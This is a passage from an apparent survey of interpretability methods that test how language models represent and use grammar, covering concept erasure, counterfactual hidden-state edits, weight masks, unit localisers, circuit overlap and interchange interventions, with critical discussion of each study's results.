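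Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the correct labels of the erased property and retrained its output layer. They call this a test of selectivity, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure. If INLP had removed only the property, the labels should restore the model's performance. In the masked setting, performance recovered fully for every property except the type of dependency link, where it remained at 20.5%.

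### Where and how much a model depends on part of speech

Erasing a property from one layer at a time shows where the model depends on it. When the input words were unmasked, Elazar and colleagues found that erasing part of speech hurt performance most at layer 11 of 12, after subtracting the effect of random erasure. Tenney, Das and Pavlick had associated part of speech with BERT's early layers, but they had measured where a probe could extract it.

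The result depends on the erasure method. When *LEACE* repeated the experiment, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and had their greatest effect in layer 6. The paper's own method removed 17 dimensions, had little effect before layer 8 and had its greatest effect in layer 11. Because it removes far fewer dimensions, its effect is easier to attribute to part of speech.

The gentler method can also erase a property from every layer at once, which INLP cannot do without reducing the output to gibberish. Erasing from every layer matters because a later layer might otherwise restore what was erased from an earlier one. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, erasing part of speech from every layer raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. SAL, an older method that ignores correlations between units, raised it to 3.24. With SAL alone,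 part of speech would have seemed more than twice as important.

*LEACE* presents these results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on part of speech. The direction of the effect seems secure to me, but its size doesn't. In Pythia, another family of models, the loss for the 12-billion-parameter version rose from 0.62 to 3.20. A baseline that uses only token frequencies reaches 2.66. A model that had lost only part of speech should still be able to use the context in other ways, so it shouldn't do worse than that baseline. Some of the increase probably comes from giving later layers states unlike any they received in training, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

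Researchers can make clearer predictions about narrower properties. When Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number, the position where the erasure mattered moved from the subject to the verb, which is the route that information about number would have to take.

### Reversing a property

Researchers who erase a property usually predict that the model will get worse, but many kinds of damage have that effect. They can make a more specific prediction if they change the property's value instead. *MidSteer* (2026) describes both edits in one framework, where erasing the property sets its covariance with the hidden states to zero and flipping it reverses the covariance's sign.

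Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, edited the syntax that BERT assigns to ambiguous sentences. "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" can continue with "were", if she saw both of them, or with "was", if "the dog" begins a new clause. Their procedure was:

1. Run the sentence through the first layers and save the hidden states.
2. Choose one of the two possible trees as the target.
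3. Measure how far the structural probe's output is from the target, and change the hidden states, not the probe, by small steps that reduce this error.
4. Pass the edited states through the remaining layers and compare the probabilities of "was" and "were".

The edits worked when they used a probe for the distance between words in the tree. With a three-layer version of that probe, editing any of layers 4 to 21 toward the tree for "were" made plural verbs more probable than editing toward the tree for "was" did. Similar edits worked on "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where the missing word can be an adverb such as "immediately" or a pronoun such as "she". Edits based on a probe for depth in the tree had no consistent effect, although that probe also scored well on ordinary tests. BERT therefore seems to use something closer to the distances than to the depths.

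Non-linear distance probes produced better edits than the linear one. Tucker and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the usual preference for simple probes. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, none of the probes produced consistent changes in the answers, even though the edited states yielded the intended trees. They suggest that this model may not use the syntax the probes detect, but acknowledge that the result can't prove it.

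Such an edit might also exploit a quirk of the network, just as tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Tucker and colleagues reply that they chose between two valid readings of the same sentence and looked for the changes that grammar predicts. This is a reasonable defence of the positive results, because an arbitrary change would be unlikely to favour "were" under one tree and "was" under the other.

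Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, developed a linear method called AlterRep. It uses INLP to find the directions for a property but, instead of deleting the components along them, sets the sign of each component to match the desired value and multiplies its size by a constant α. Reversing the component of h = (1, 2) along w = (0.6, 0.8) with α = 1 gives

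(−0.32, 0.24) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.64, −1.52)

This is the mirror image of h, with a component of −2.2 along w. The experiments used α = 4, which would make the component −8.8. That is a large change, though Ravfogel and colleagues report similar trends for other values of α.

They studied sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The missing verb lies outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT uses the clause boundary, an edit that marks the verb as inside the clause should make BERT predict a verb that agrees with "officers". They trained the classifiers only on past-tense sentences, where verbs such as "liked" don't show number, so that the edits wouldn't change number by mistake. They then changed BERT's representation of the missing verb along eight directions, in one layer at a time.

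Before the edit, BERT gave the wrong verb form ("is" or "are") an average probability of 8%. Marking the verb as inside the relative clause raised this by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect in layer 7. Marking it as outside the clause lowered the probability by at most 2 points because it was already low, but the reduction reached 16 points where BERT had initially preferred the wrong verb. As predicted, the edits had no significant effect when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, or when the sentence had no relative clause.

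Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on others, though less strongly, so BERT's representation of these clauses seems partly abstract. Edits along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. A probe could detect the boundary in every layer, but in the standard 12-layer BERT only edits in layers 5 to 8 affected the verb as grammar predicts.

The reductions in error matter most for the argument, because damage to the model would not explain why the opposite edit helps BERT with the sentences it had got wrong. Any damage might raise errors only in sentences with a misleading noun, since those are the hardest.

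### Incomplete erasure and collateral damage

An edit can change too little or too much. If traces of a property survive, the model may still use them, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model did not need the property. If the edit also changes other information, the researcher may credit the property with an effect it does not have.

Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers and then trained new linear probes on the later ones. With unmasked words, these probes scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. Later layers had apparently turned non-linear traces that survived the erasure back into a form that a linear probe could read. For this reason, Ravfogel and colleagues recommend using linear erasure only before a linear classifier, such as the last layer of a network.

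*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove non-linear traces by using the gradients of a neural probe. A general method for removing such traces may be impossible. *LEACE* notes that non-linear erasers designed for one family of classifiers have failed against others, and that a state could in principle contain a property in encrypted form. It argues that linear erasure may be enough in practice because networks often seem to encode features in linear subspaces.

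A stronger objection is that INLP needlessly damages useful information unrelated to the property, which, according to *LEACE*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma showed both mathematically and by experiment in 2022. Even a perfect eraser could remove information about other properties, because linguistic properties are correlated in ordinary text. English subjects usually come before the verb, so a classifier trained to recognise subjects may rely partly on word position, and erasing its direction would then remove some information about position too. Elazar and colleagues concede that what they remove only approximates the abstract property, and they advise caution about causal conclusions. They add that amnesic probing does not depend on INLP, which researchers can replace as better erasers appear.

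Ravfogel and colleagues defend their method by arguing that a predicted change in behaviour is evidence that the model uses the property, but that the absence of a change is weak evidence against it, because later non-linear layers may transform the edited state in unforeseen ways. I think this is right, provided that the prediction is specific enough to rule out side effects of the edit as the cause, as it was for relative clauses.

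One can also measure both failures. Canby and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2024, and Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied it to several editing methods. It uses separate probes that play no part in the edit:

- **Completeness** is the probability that a probe for the edited property assigns to the intended new value.
- **Selectivity** is 1 minus the change in the output of a probe for an unrelated property, as a share of the largest possible change.
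- **Reliability** is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit has to do well on both.

On subject-verb agreement in a small Pythia model, AlterRep scored 0.995 for completeness but only 0.32 for selectivity. It reversed the subject's grammatical number but also disturbed that of another noun. A one-step gradient edit scored only 0.44 for completeness but 0.996 for selectivity.

Khorasani and colleagues proposed a method that needs no probe to make the edit. Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI) repeatedly changes the hidden state in the direction that most increases the margin

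score("are") − score("is")

At the last layer, this direction is the difference between the two words' rows in the model's output matrix. HDMI scored 0.93 for completeness and 0.85 for selectivity on the same Pythia model, and 0.94 and 0.81 on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

These scores are good, but HDMI reverses AlterRep's test: it changes the preference for a verb and tests whether a probe for the subject's number changes its output to match, rather than changing a linguistic property and testing the verb. Khorasani and colleagues judge the edits only by such probes, not by the text the model produces, and by default they edit the last layer, where the model has finished computing the verb. A high score there shows that the direction favouring "are" overlaps with what the probe classifies as plural, but not that the model used the subject's number to choose the verb.

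### Readable but not steerable

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) compared reading and editing at eight points in the training of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. A linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly at every point, even after only 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. To test editing, Xun added the probe's direction to the hidden state and measured how far this raised the correct answer's score above that of its closest rival, compared with adding random directions of the same length.

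In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the probe's direction had no detectable effect beyond that of random directions. In four of the five exceptions, all within the first 2,000 training steps, it made the correct answer less likely. In the fifth, the largest model at step 8,000, it made the correct answer more likely, but this effect had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of 48 results would fall outside the range that Xun counts as no effect by chance, so the single positive result is weak evidence of a real effect.

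The variable's presence along the probe's direction grew during training, by a factor of 57 in the largest model, but the effect of the edit did not grow to match. Xun concludes that the model represents the variable more and more strongly but makes relatively little use of that component to compute its output. However, the measurements were noisier in larger models. In the two largest, the typical effect of a random direction was about 0.03, more than the largest effect of a probe direction anywhere in the study (0.016), so a small real effect could have gone unnoticed.

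The study has limited implications for grammar because its tasks were controlled contrasts between answer formats, not syntactic ones, and its edit was a single push at one place in the network. Xun chose the simplest edit to test whether a direction that is good for reading a representation is also good for editing it, and reports that stronger pushes did not help. But AlterRep, which changes several directions at once and sets each component according to its current sign, did affect BERT's verb predictions. Edits along the polar probe's directions also changed the probability of Llama 3's answers about relations between entities.

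A probe's direction can also be a poor choice for an edit because it can differ from the direction between the average states of the two classes. In the two-number example, the probe reads number best along (0.6, 0.8), but the average plural state differs from the average singular one by (1, 2). Pushing a singular state along the probe's direction changes the probe's score without moving the state towards where plural states usually lie. Xun suggests choosing directions by their causal effect, as learned subspace swaps do, instead of by how well a probe can read them.

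## Looking for components that specialise in a linguistic function, from 2021

In modular analysis, researchers test whether a model has a part that specialises in one linguistic function, such as agreement. They search for a set of units or weights that carries out the function, ablate it, and check whether the model loses that function but keeps others.

Some of the earliest results came from LSTMs. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) used targeted ablation to identify individual units responsible for number agreement. Such units are natural in an LSTM, because to predict "are" in "the keys to the cabinet are", its state has to retain the fact that "keys" is plural while the network reads "to the cabinet". A transformer can look back at "keys" through attention, so it has less need to store the number in one place.

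One selective failure is weak evidence of specialisation. Suppose ablating some units lowers accuracy on agreement from 95% to 70%, but on filler-gap dependencies only from 95% to 94%. The units may specialise in agreement, or agreement may be easier to disrupt. Finding other units whose ablation impairs filler-gap dependencies but spares agreement would rule out the second explanation. This pair of results is a double dissociation, which *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) calls the gold standard for establishing modularity in neuroscience.

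### Learning which weights to keep

A network with N weights has 2^N possible subsets of weights, far too many to test. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore learn a mask, which has one on-off switch for each weight:

1. Train the network as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Choose a target task that requires only the function of interest.
3. Give each weight wᵢ an adjustable score lᵢ. The probability of keeping the weight is σ(lᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). All scores start at about 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.9.
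4. Draw a random value sᵢ between 0 and 1 that depends on the score, and round it to a switch bᵢ of 0 or 1.
5. Run the network with the weights wᵢbᵢ and measure its error on the target task.
6. Adjust the scores to reduce this error plus a penalty, α Σ lᵢ, which pushes down the score of every weight that the task does not need.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6, and finally keep the weights for which σ(lᵢ) is above 0.5.

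The random value in step 4 is

sᵢ = σ( (lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ )

where U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and a lower τ pushes sᵢ closer to 0 or 1. A small change in the score usually leaves the rounded switch unchanged, so rounding gives training no gradient to follow. Csordás and colleagues use the gradient of sᵢ in its place. They still round the switches when running the network, because fractional ones could rescale the weights and so change the function that the network computes.

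Inverting a finished mask deletes exactly the weights that the target task needed. In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM to add two separate pairs of two-digit numbers, a + b and c + d (keeping only the last two digits of each sum). They learned a mask for each sum and tested the masks and their inverses:

| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
| --- | --- | --- |
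| Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All the others | 2% | 100% |
| Mask for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All the others | 99% | 2% |

This is an almost perfect double dissociation, but between two copies of the same operation, addition, which the network had learned twice. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared weights, especially in the first and last layers. They concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

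The same could happen with grammar. If two constructions dissociate in a language model, the model might process them as different phenomena, or it might have learned one rule in two places. Csordás and colleagues found a related pattern in LSTMs and transformers trained on SCAN, a set of artificial text commands. The networks used some weights only for particular combinations of commands, although the same rules governed the other combinations.

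Inverted masks have the opposite problem when two functions share some weights. If agreement and coreference both depend on the weights that recognise nouns, deleting all the weights agreement depends on will impair coreference too, even if the two functions share no other weights.

### Masks as probes

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used masks to address the old worry that a probe may learn its task from the annotated examples. Their subnetwork probe learns which of BERT's weights to delete so that the remaining weights, with a simple output layer, can label parts of speech or dependency links.

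They draw a random value Sᵢ for each switch, much as in step 4 above, but stretch it before use:

Zᵢ = min(1, max(0, 1.2 Sᵢ − 0.1))

The stretching lets a switch be exactly 0 or 1 during training without rounding. The penalty is the average probability that a switch is not zero. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same formula. One switch can control a weight, a unit or a matrix.

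To see how much the probe could learn by itself, Cao and colleagues also applied it to a BERT with random layers but trained word vectors, and to one with random values throughout. They compared it with an ordinary probe that has one hidden layer. The scores are accuracy for parts of speech, labelled attachment for dependency links, and F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, for names:

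| Task | Probe | Pretrained BERT | Random layers | All random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | Ordinary | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency links | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Ordinary | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | Ordinary | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

For dependency links, pretraining the layers added about 33 points to the subnetwork probe's score and 23 to the ordinary probe's. Cao and colleagues conclude that their probe is better at finding properties in a trained model and worse at learning them on its own. The first claim holds for all three tasks, but the second doesn't hold for parts of speech, where the subnetwork probe also scored slightly higher than the ordinary probe on both random models.

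Besides finding existing functions, masks can create ones that the intact network lacks. For example, a unit might add the grammatical number of the subject to that of the nearest noun, so that its value does not identify either. If a mask deletes the weight for the nearest noun, the unit's value depends only on the subject's number and identifies it perfectly. Such masks may account for some of the scores for random layers, but the trained word vectors and output layer must also contribute, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

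A coarser mask can add less information of its own. BERT's layers contain 72 matrices of 768 by 768 weights. With one switch per matrix, or 72 bits in total, the subnetwork probe still did well on parts of speech and dependency links, while the ordinary probe deteriorated sharply at around 20,000 bits. The count excludes the output layer, which both probes must train.

The weights that the masks kept for parts of speech were in BERT's lowest layers, followed by those for dependency links and then named entities. Tenney, Das and Pavlick had found the same order with edge probing. In the random model, the masks spread evenly over the layers, so the order must come from pretraining. The masks show which weights can be extracted from BERT to make a tagger, but the experiment did not test whether BERT needs the same weights to predict words.

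*Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers* (2021) uses the idea similarly, learning masks over BERT's weights or hidden states to obtain separate representations of different kinds of information, such as syntax and meaning. The masks often separated these better than methods that could retrain all of BERT's weights.

### From masks to ablation

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) combined masks with ablation to test whether a network splits a task into parts. They trained a small four-layer BERT to find the odd one out among four sentences. In one version, three sentences had a singular subject and a singular verb, as in "the author in front of the ministers is short", and the fourth had a plural subject or a plural verb. The task therefore involves checking both the subject and the verb.

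The researchers learned a mask for each check. If the network performs the checks separately, the weights in the subject mask should do better when the odd sentence has the wrong subject than when it has the wrong verb. Without those weights, the network should do worse on wrong subjects than on wrong verbs. If the network has only memorised what a correct sentence looks like as a whole, neither difference should appear.

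Both differences appeared, although most models did not split the task perfectly. Language models with ordinary pretraining showed the pattern more consistently. The networks were trained on a task designed to have two parts, so the evidence shows that a transformer can learn a modular solution, but not that a language model handles agreement this way when it predicts words.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, developed a method that needs no new output layer. They take one attention or MLP block of a frozen model and learn a mask that selects which of its units to keep. Training favours masks that place the block's outputs for singular subjects close together and far from its outputs for plural subjects. To test the mask, they pick one singular and one plural output as references and label each new output by the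 nearer one. They then delete the selected units from the full model and check whether its predictions change.

They first tried circuit probing on arithmetic, where they knew which quantities the model needed to compute. A transformer that computes a² + b (modulo 113) does not need to compute b², yet linear and non-linear probes recovered b² with 100% accuracy. Circuit probing reached 54.9%, where guessing would give 50%. In this case, at least, the mask did not create a function that the model lacked.

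The ablation distinguished less clearly between a² and b², because deleting the units selected for either one destroyed the model's performance. Lepori and colleagues reply that the nearest-reference test had already shown that the units selected for b² did not compute it, so they had no reason to expect any particular effect from removing them. This is a fair defence of using the two tests together, but it means that damage after an ablation does not by itself identify the function of the ablated part.

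In GPT-2 small, they looked for the subject's number at the last word before the verb, in sentences with one misleading noun. The clearest result came from the attention block in layer 6. Deleting the selected units made the model substantially worse at choosing between "is" and "are", including in new sentences with two misleading nouns. Deleting the same number of random units from outside the selection did no harm. They found the same pattern when the model had to choose between "themselves" and "himself" or "herself". In GPT-2 Medium, the method worked for these pronouns but did not find a circuit for subject-verb agreement.

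The random units control for the amount of damage. Comparing against them shows that agreement depends more on the selected units than on others, but not that the selected units have few other functions. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that units usually have several functions, and they rely on small masks to limit the problem.

Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse feature circuits*, built circuits for subject-verb agreement from finer components, which they found with sparse autoencoders. These are extra networks trained to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Ideally, each direction has one meaning, even where a unit has several. The drawback is that every model needs its own autoencoders.

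### A localiser borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists often find specialised brain regions with a functional localiser, a contrast between two kinds of stimulus. To find areas that process faces, they compare the brain's responses to faces and to other objects. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, adapted this to grammar in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They applied it separately to each of the 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP:

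1. Run the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences through the model.
2. Record the size of each unit's activation in the residual stream, ignoring its sign, at the last token of each sentence.
3. For each unit, compute a t statistic, which is the difference between its averages for the two kinds of sentence divided by the uncertainty of that difference.
4. Select the 1% of units with the highest values.

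The selection was stable. When the researchers split the 1,000 pairs for a phenomenon into halves and ran the localiser on each, the two sets of units overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. When they randomly labelled half of the grammatical sentences "ungrammatical" as a control, the overlap was 1.03%, about the level expected by chance.

They next set the selected units to zero and tested the model on the half of the pairs that the localiser had not seen. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. The average hides large differences between models:

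| Model | Average drop in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 20.91 |
| Mistral, 7B | 12.72 |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.54 |
| Falcon 3, 3B | 5.28 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.92 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 0.76 |

Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop is 3.9 points. There is little evidence that the selected units matter in DeepSeek, where the effects were also inconsistent across phenomena. Phenomena with more stable selections did not show larger drops, so a unit can respond reliably to a grammatical contrast without the model depending on it much.

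The contrast with random units also depends on how many units one removes and what one puts in their place:

| Units removed | Replacement | Selected units | Random units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% | Average | 7.88 | 5.82 |

At 5%, random damage accounts for most of the drop. There is no natural cutoff for calling a unit specialised, and a looser threshold makes units look much less specialised.

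Kryvosheieva and colleagues then compared the units selected for different phenomena. No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 phenomena in any model, which counts against a general-purpose set of syntax units. The main overlap was among agreement phenomena. On average, two sets of pairs testing determiner-noun agreement, as in "these casseroles", shared 69% of their units, compared with 40% for subject-verb agreement and 23% for anaphor agreement. Sets testing different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23%, while agreement and other phenomena shared 6% to 8%.

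Gemma showed similar tendencies for Russian and Chinese, though not for every kind of agreement. Agreement phenomena in English shared 10% of their units with Russian and 2% with Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for these models, but one of their controls makes this less certain. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which made the sentences odd in meaning but not ungrammatical, and ran the localiser on this contrast. The resulting units had a 13% overlap with the agreement units. This is lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement, as they stress, but only slightly, and it is well above the overlap between agreement and other syntactic phenomena. Some of the shared units may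 therefore respond to any unexpected word.

The subject is plural in both "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", so a unit that only carried the number of "cats" to the verb should respond the same way to both. Contrasting these sentences therefore also favours units that react after the error has occurred. This may be why the localiser mostly found MLP units in the final layers for subject-verb agreement, while circuit probing, which examined the position just before the verb, pointed to attention in the middle of GPT-2 small. Kryvosheieva and colleagues note that grammatical knowledge involves more than detecting violations.

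The study also does not establish a double dissociation, because it ablated the units for each phenomenon and tested only that phenomenon. Showing that agreement units serve agreement in particular would require ablating them and testing filler-gap dependencies, then ablating the filler-gap units and testing agreement.

### The problem of outlier units

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) object to an earlier use of the same localiser. AlKhamissi and colleagues had compared sentences with lists of non-words to find a "language network" in language models, and shown that setting its units to zero impaired the models. Hanna and colleagues point out that a few outlier units in each layer can have values up to 20 times larger than the rest, and argue that a method based on differences in activation is likely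 to select them. Merely storing these units with less precision can ruin a model's performance, so the damage from setting them to zero may be unrelated to language.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues used this localiser, so the objection also applies to their study. It is weaker against their selection of units, because multiplying all of a unit's values by 20 does not change its t statistic. Their control with random labels would also probably have shown a high overlap if the same outliers kept appearing.

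The objection remains serious for the ablation. If the selected units include even a few outliers, setting them to zero could do far more harm than zeroing ordinary units, and a random 1% of units might contain a different number of outliers. Replacing each unit's value with its own average would disrupt the model less. But Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their mean ablation as replacing the values with a single average over all units in all layers. In most of the models this average was almost exactly zero, and the results for five of them closely matched those of zero ablation.

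Hanna and colleagues use values from a contrasting input instead of zeros to find circuits. They define a circuit as a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that can produce the model's behaviour on a task while every other connection carries the contrasting values. For agreement, the model reads "The keys on the cabinet", and connections outside the circuit carry values from "The key on the cabinet".

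The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the behaviour it restores, calculated as in activation patching. For example, the full model's preference for the right answer might be 0.8 on the original input and −0.8 on the contrasting one, a difference of 1.6. If the preference is 0.56 when only the circuit carries the original values, the circuit has restored 1.36 of that difference, so its faithfulness is 85%. Hanna and colleagues added connections in order of estimated importance until the circuit reached the 85% they required. To estimate each connection's importance, they used gradients to approximate the effect that path patching would measure.

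### Circuits for formal and functional tasks

Their study tested a hypothesis from neuroscience. A large body of research holds that one network in the human brain handles the form of language, including grammar and word meaning, and is separate from regions for reasoning and world knowledge. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, Hanna and colleagues found circuits for five "formal" tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of invented nouns, and five "functional" ones, such as naming capital cities and keeping track of which object is in which box. If the models were organised in the same way as the brain, formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with functional ones.

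Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between circuits as intersection over union, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional one. They conclude that there is no single region for formal language tasks.

The numbers here are close to those for the shared agreement units, although the two findings seem to conflict. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared sets of equal size and reported the share x that two sets have in common. The corresponding intersection over union is x/(2 − x), so their 15% to 23% becomes 0.08 to 0.13. The two studies judge similar figures differently because they use different baselines. Kryvosheieva and colleagues call theirs overlap because it exceeds what they found for other phenomena, while Hanna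 and colleagues call 0.15 low because they were looking for one unified network. The comparison is only rough, since the first study counts units and the second counts connections.

Differences in circuit size also lower intersection over union. On average, the agreement circuit had 0.71% of a model's connections and the circuit for remembering the colours of objects had 3.00%, so their overlap could not have exceeded about 0.24 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how much of each circuit the others contained, and again found no clear formal region. Every circuit included all of the model's MLPs, but leaving out the connections common to all circuits lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

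Hanna and colleagues found more support for the hypothesis with a different measure, each circuit's faithfulness on the other tasks. The median was 0.11 for formal circuits on other formal tasks and 0.14 for functional circuits on other functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when the circuit and task were of different types. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or individual units instead of connections. They argue that this measure is informative because it gives more weight to the parts that matter most for a task.

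A typical formal circuit still recovered only about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task, which suggests some shared parts but hardly a common grammar module. The test also measures whether a circuit is enough for a second task, whereas a double dissociation requires removing the circuit and seeing which tasks fail. Hanna and colleagues add that a threshold other than 85% might change their results.

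### Functions that no unit carries alone

Any search over units can miss a function that is spread across many of them. For example, in a hidden state with two units (a, b), function A might depend on a + b and function B on a − b. For the state (3, 1), A receives 4 and B receives 2. Setting unit a to zero gives (0, 1), which changes both values, to 1 for A and −1 for B. Separating the functions requires rotating the axes. Removing the component along the direction (1, 1) gives (1, −1), so A receives 0 and B still receives 2.

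A rotation isn't enough if A depends on a and B on a + b, because the two directions are not perpendicular and removing one also disturbs the other. They can still be separated by using a and a + b as the coordinates. The state (3, 1) then has coordinates 3 and 4. Setting the first to 0 and keeping the second at 4 gives (0, 4) in the original coordinates, so A receives 0 and B still receives 4.

Saha and colleagues turn this into a hierarchy of three tests. They learn a map Q that divides the hidden state into a part for A, a part for B and a remainder. In the strictest test, Q may only sort units into groups. In the next it may rotate the axes, and in the loosest it may be any invertible linear map, with a limit on how strongly it can stretch some directions relative to others. They measure the separation with a double dissociation index:

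DDI = max( min(Δ_A, Δ_B) − max(c_A, c_B), 0 )

Δ_A is the drop in accuracy on A after removing A's part, and c_A is the drop on A after removing B's part. Δ_B and c_B are the corresponding drops on B. The index is positive only if the smaller intended effect (Δ_A or Δ_B) exceeds the larger side effect (c_A or c_B).

Their clearest evidence comes from recurrent networks with 256 units. Ten of these had learned to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue:

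| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the side effects are 2.6 and 3.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Groups of units and rotations both gave values near zero. In another set of networks, trained on 11 tasks, the index for one pair of unrelated tasks was 0.00 with groups of units, 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with a general linear map.

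Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible map could produce such a result by itself. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts gave an average index of 0.0009 in the motion and colour networks, and maps trained on shuffled answers gave 0.010. The method also failed to separate pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, as it should. These controls make it unlikely that the separation is an artefact of the map.

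The same networks provide another example of information that is present but unused. A single direction predicted motion strength well (R² = 0.77), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks depended on a subspace of about 15 dimensions.

In the language-model experiments, Saha and colleagues averaged each sentence's hidden states in the penultimate layer of GPT-2 XL and two small Pythia models. They then trained a map to place paraphrases close together in one subspace and sentences with the same grammatical template close together in another. They tested whether each subspace retrieved the right kind of neighbour for new sentences. These experiments removed nothing from a running model, although the paper's abstract says that syntax and semantics dissociate "under subspace ablation".

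They scored this by the advantage of the intended subspace over the other, as a share of the intended subspace's accuracy. Looking only at the nearest neighbour, GPT-2 XL gave these results:

| Type of map | Retrieving the same syntax | Retrieving the same meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of units | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The three maps are in the same order as in the recurrent networks. However, a trained map that retrieves similar sentences is a kind of probe, so these scores do not show that the model's own computation separates syntax from meaning. The controls with random maps and shuffled labels covered recurrent networks and vision models, but not language models.

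Simpler cues may also explain some of the retrieval. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share many words, but consider the syntactic result more striking because sentences with the same template rarely have the same word in the same position. Yet every sentence in their published set of examples, which includes "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting", contains "through", "their" and "when". A subspace that encoded these function words could retrieve the sentences without representing their structure.

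Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests as the next step for their vision and language experiments. For language, one would remove the syntactic subspace while the model is running and check that the model fails on grammatical agreement but can still tell paraphrases from unrelated sentences. One would then remove the semantic subspace instead and check for the reverse pattern.

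## Interchange interventions and causal abstraction, from 2020

Activation patching can show that a hidden state affects the verb, but not what the state contributes. An interchange intervention is a patch that tests an explicit hypothesis, written as a small algorithm. For agreement, the algorithm could be:

1. Find the subject.
2. Store its number in a variable, NUMBER.
3. Choose "are" if NUMBER is plural and "is" if it is singular.

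The researcher aligns the algorithm's variable NUMBER with a place in the network, such as the hidden state at the last word in layer 10, and makes the same swap in both. If the base sentence is "The keys to the cabinet" and the source is "The child near the cars", replacing the base's value of NUMBER with the source's makes the algorithm give "is". In the network, the researcher patches the source's hidden state into the base run and checks whether "is" becomes more probable than "are". If the source is "The dogs near the car", both the algorithm and the network should still give "are".

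The algorithm makes a prediction for every pair of sentences, even if they share no words. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the prediction:

IIA = (1/|P|) Σ_{(b,s)∈P} [ N(b, L ← s) = A(b, X ← s) ]

Here P is the set of pairs, N(b, L ← s) is the network's output on base b when the value at place L comes from source s, and A(b, X ← s) is the algorithm's output when variable X comes from s. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If the base and source subjects have the same grammatical number in half the pairs, even a useless alignment, to a place with no effect on the verb, scores 50%, because the verb should stay the same in those pairs.

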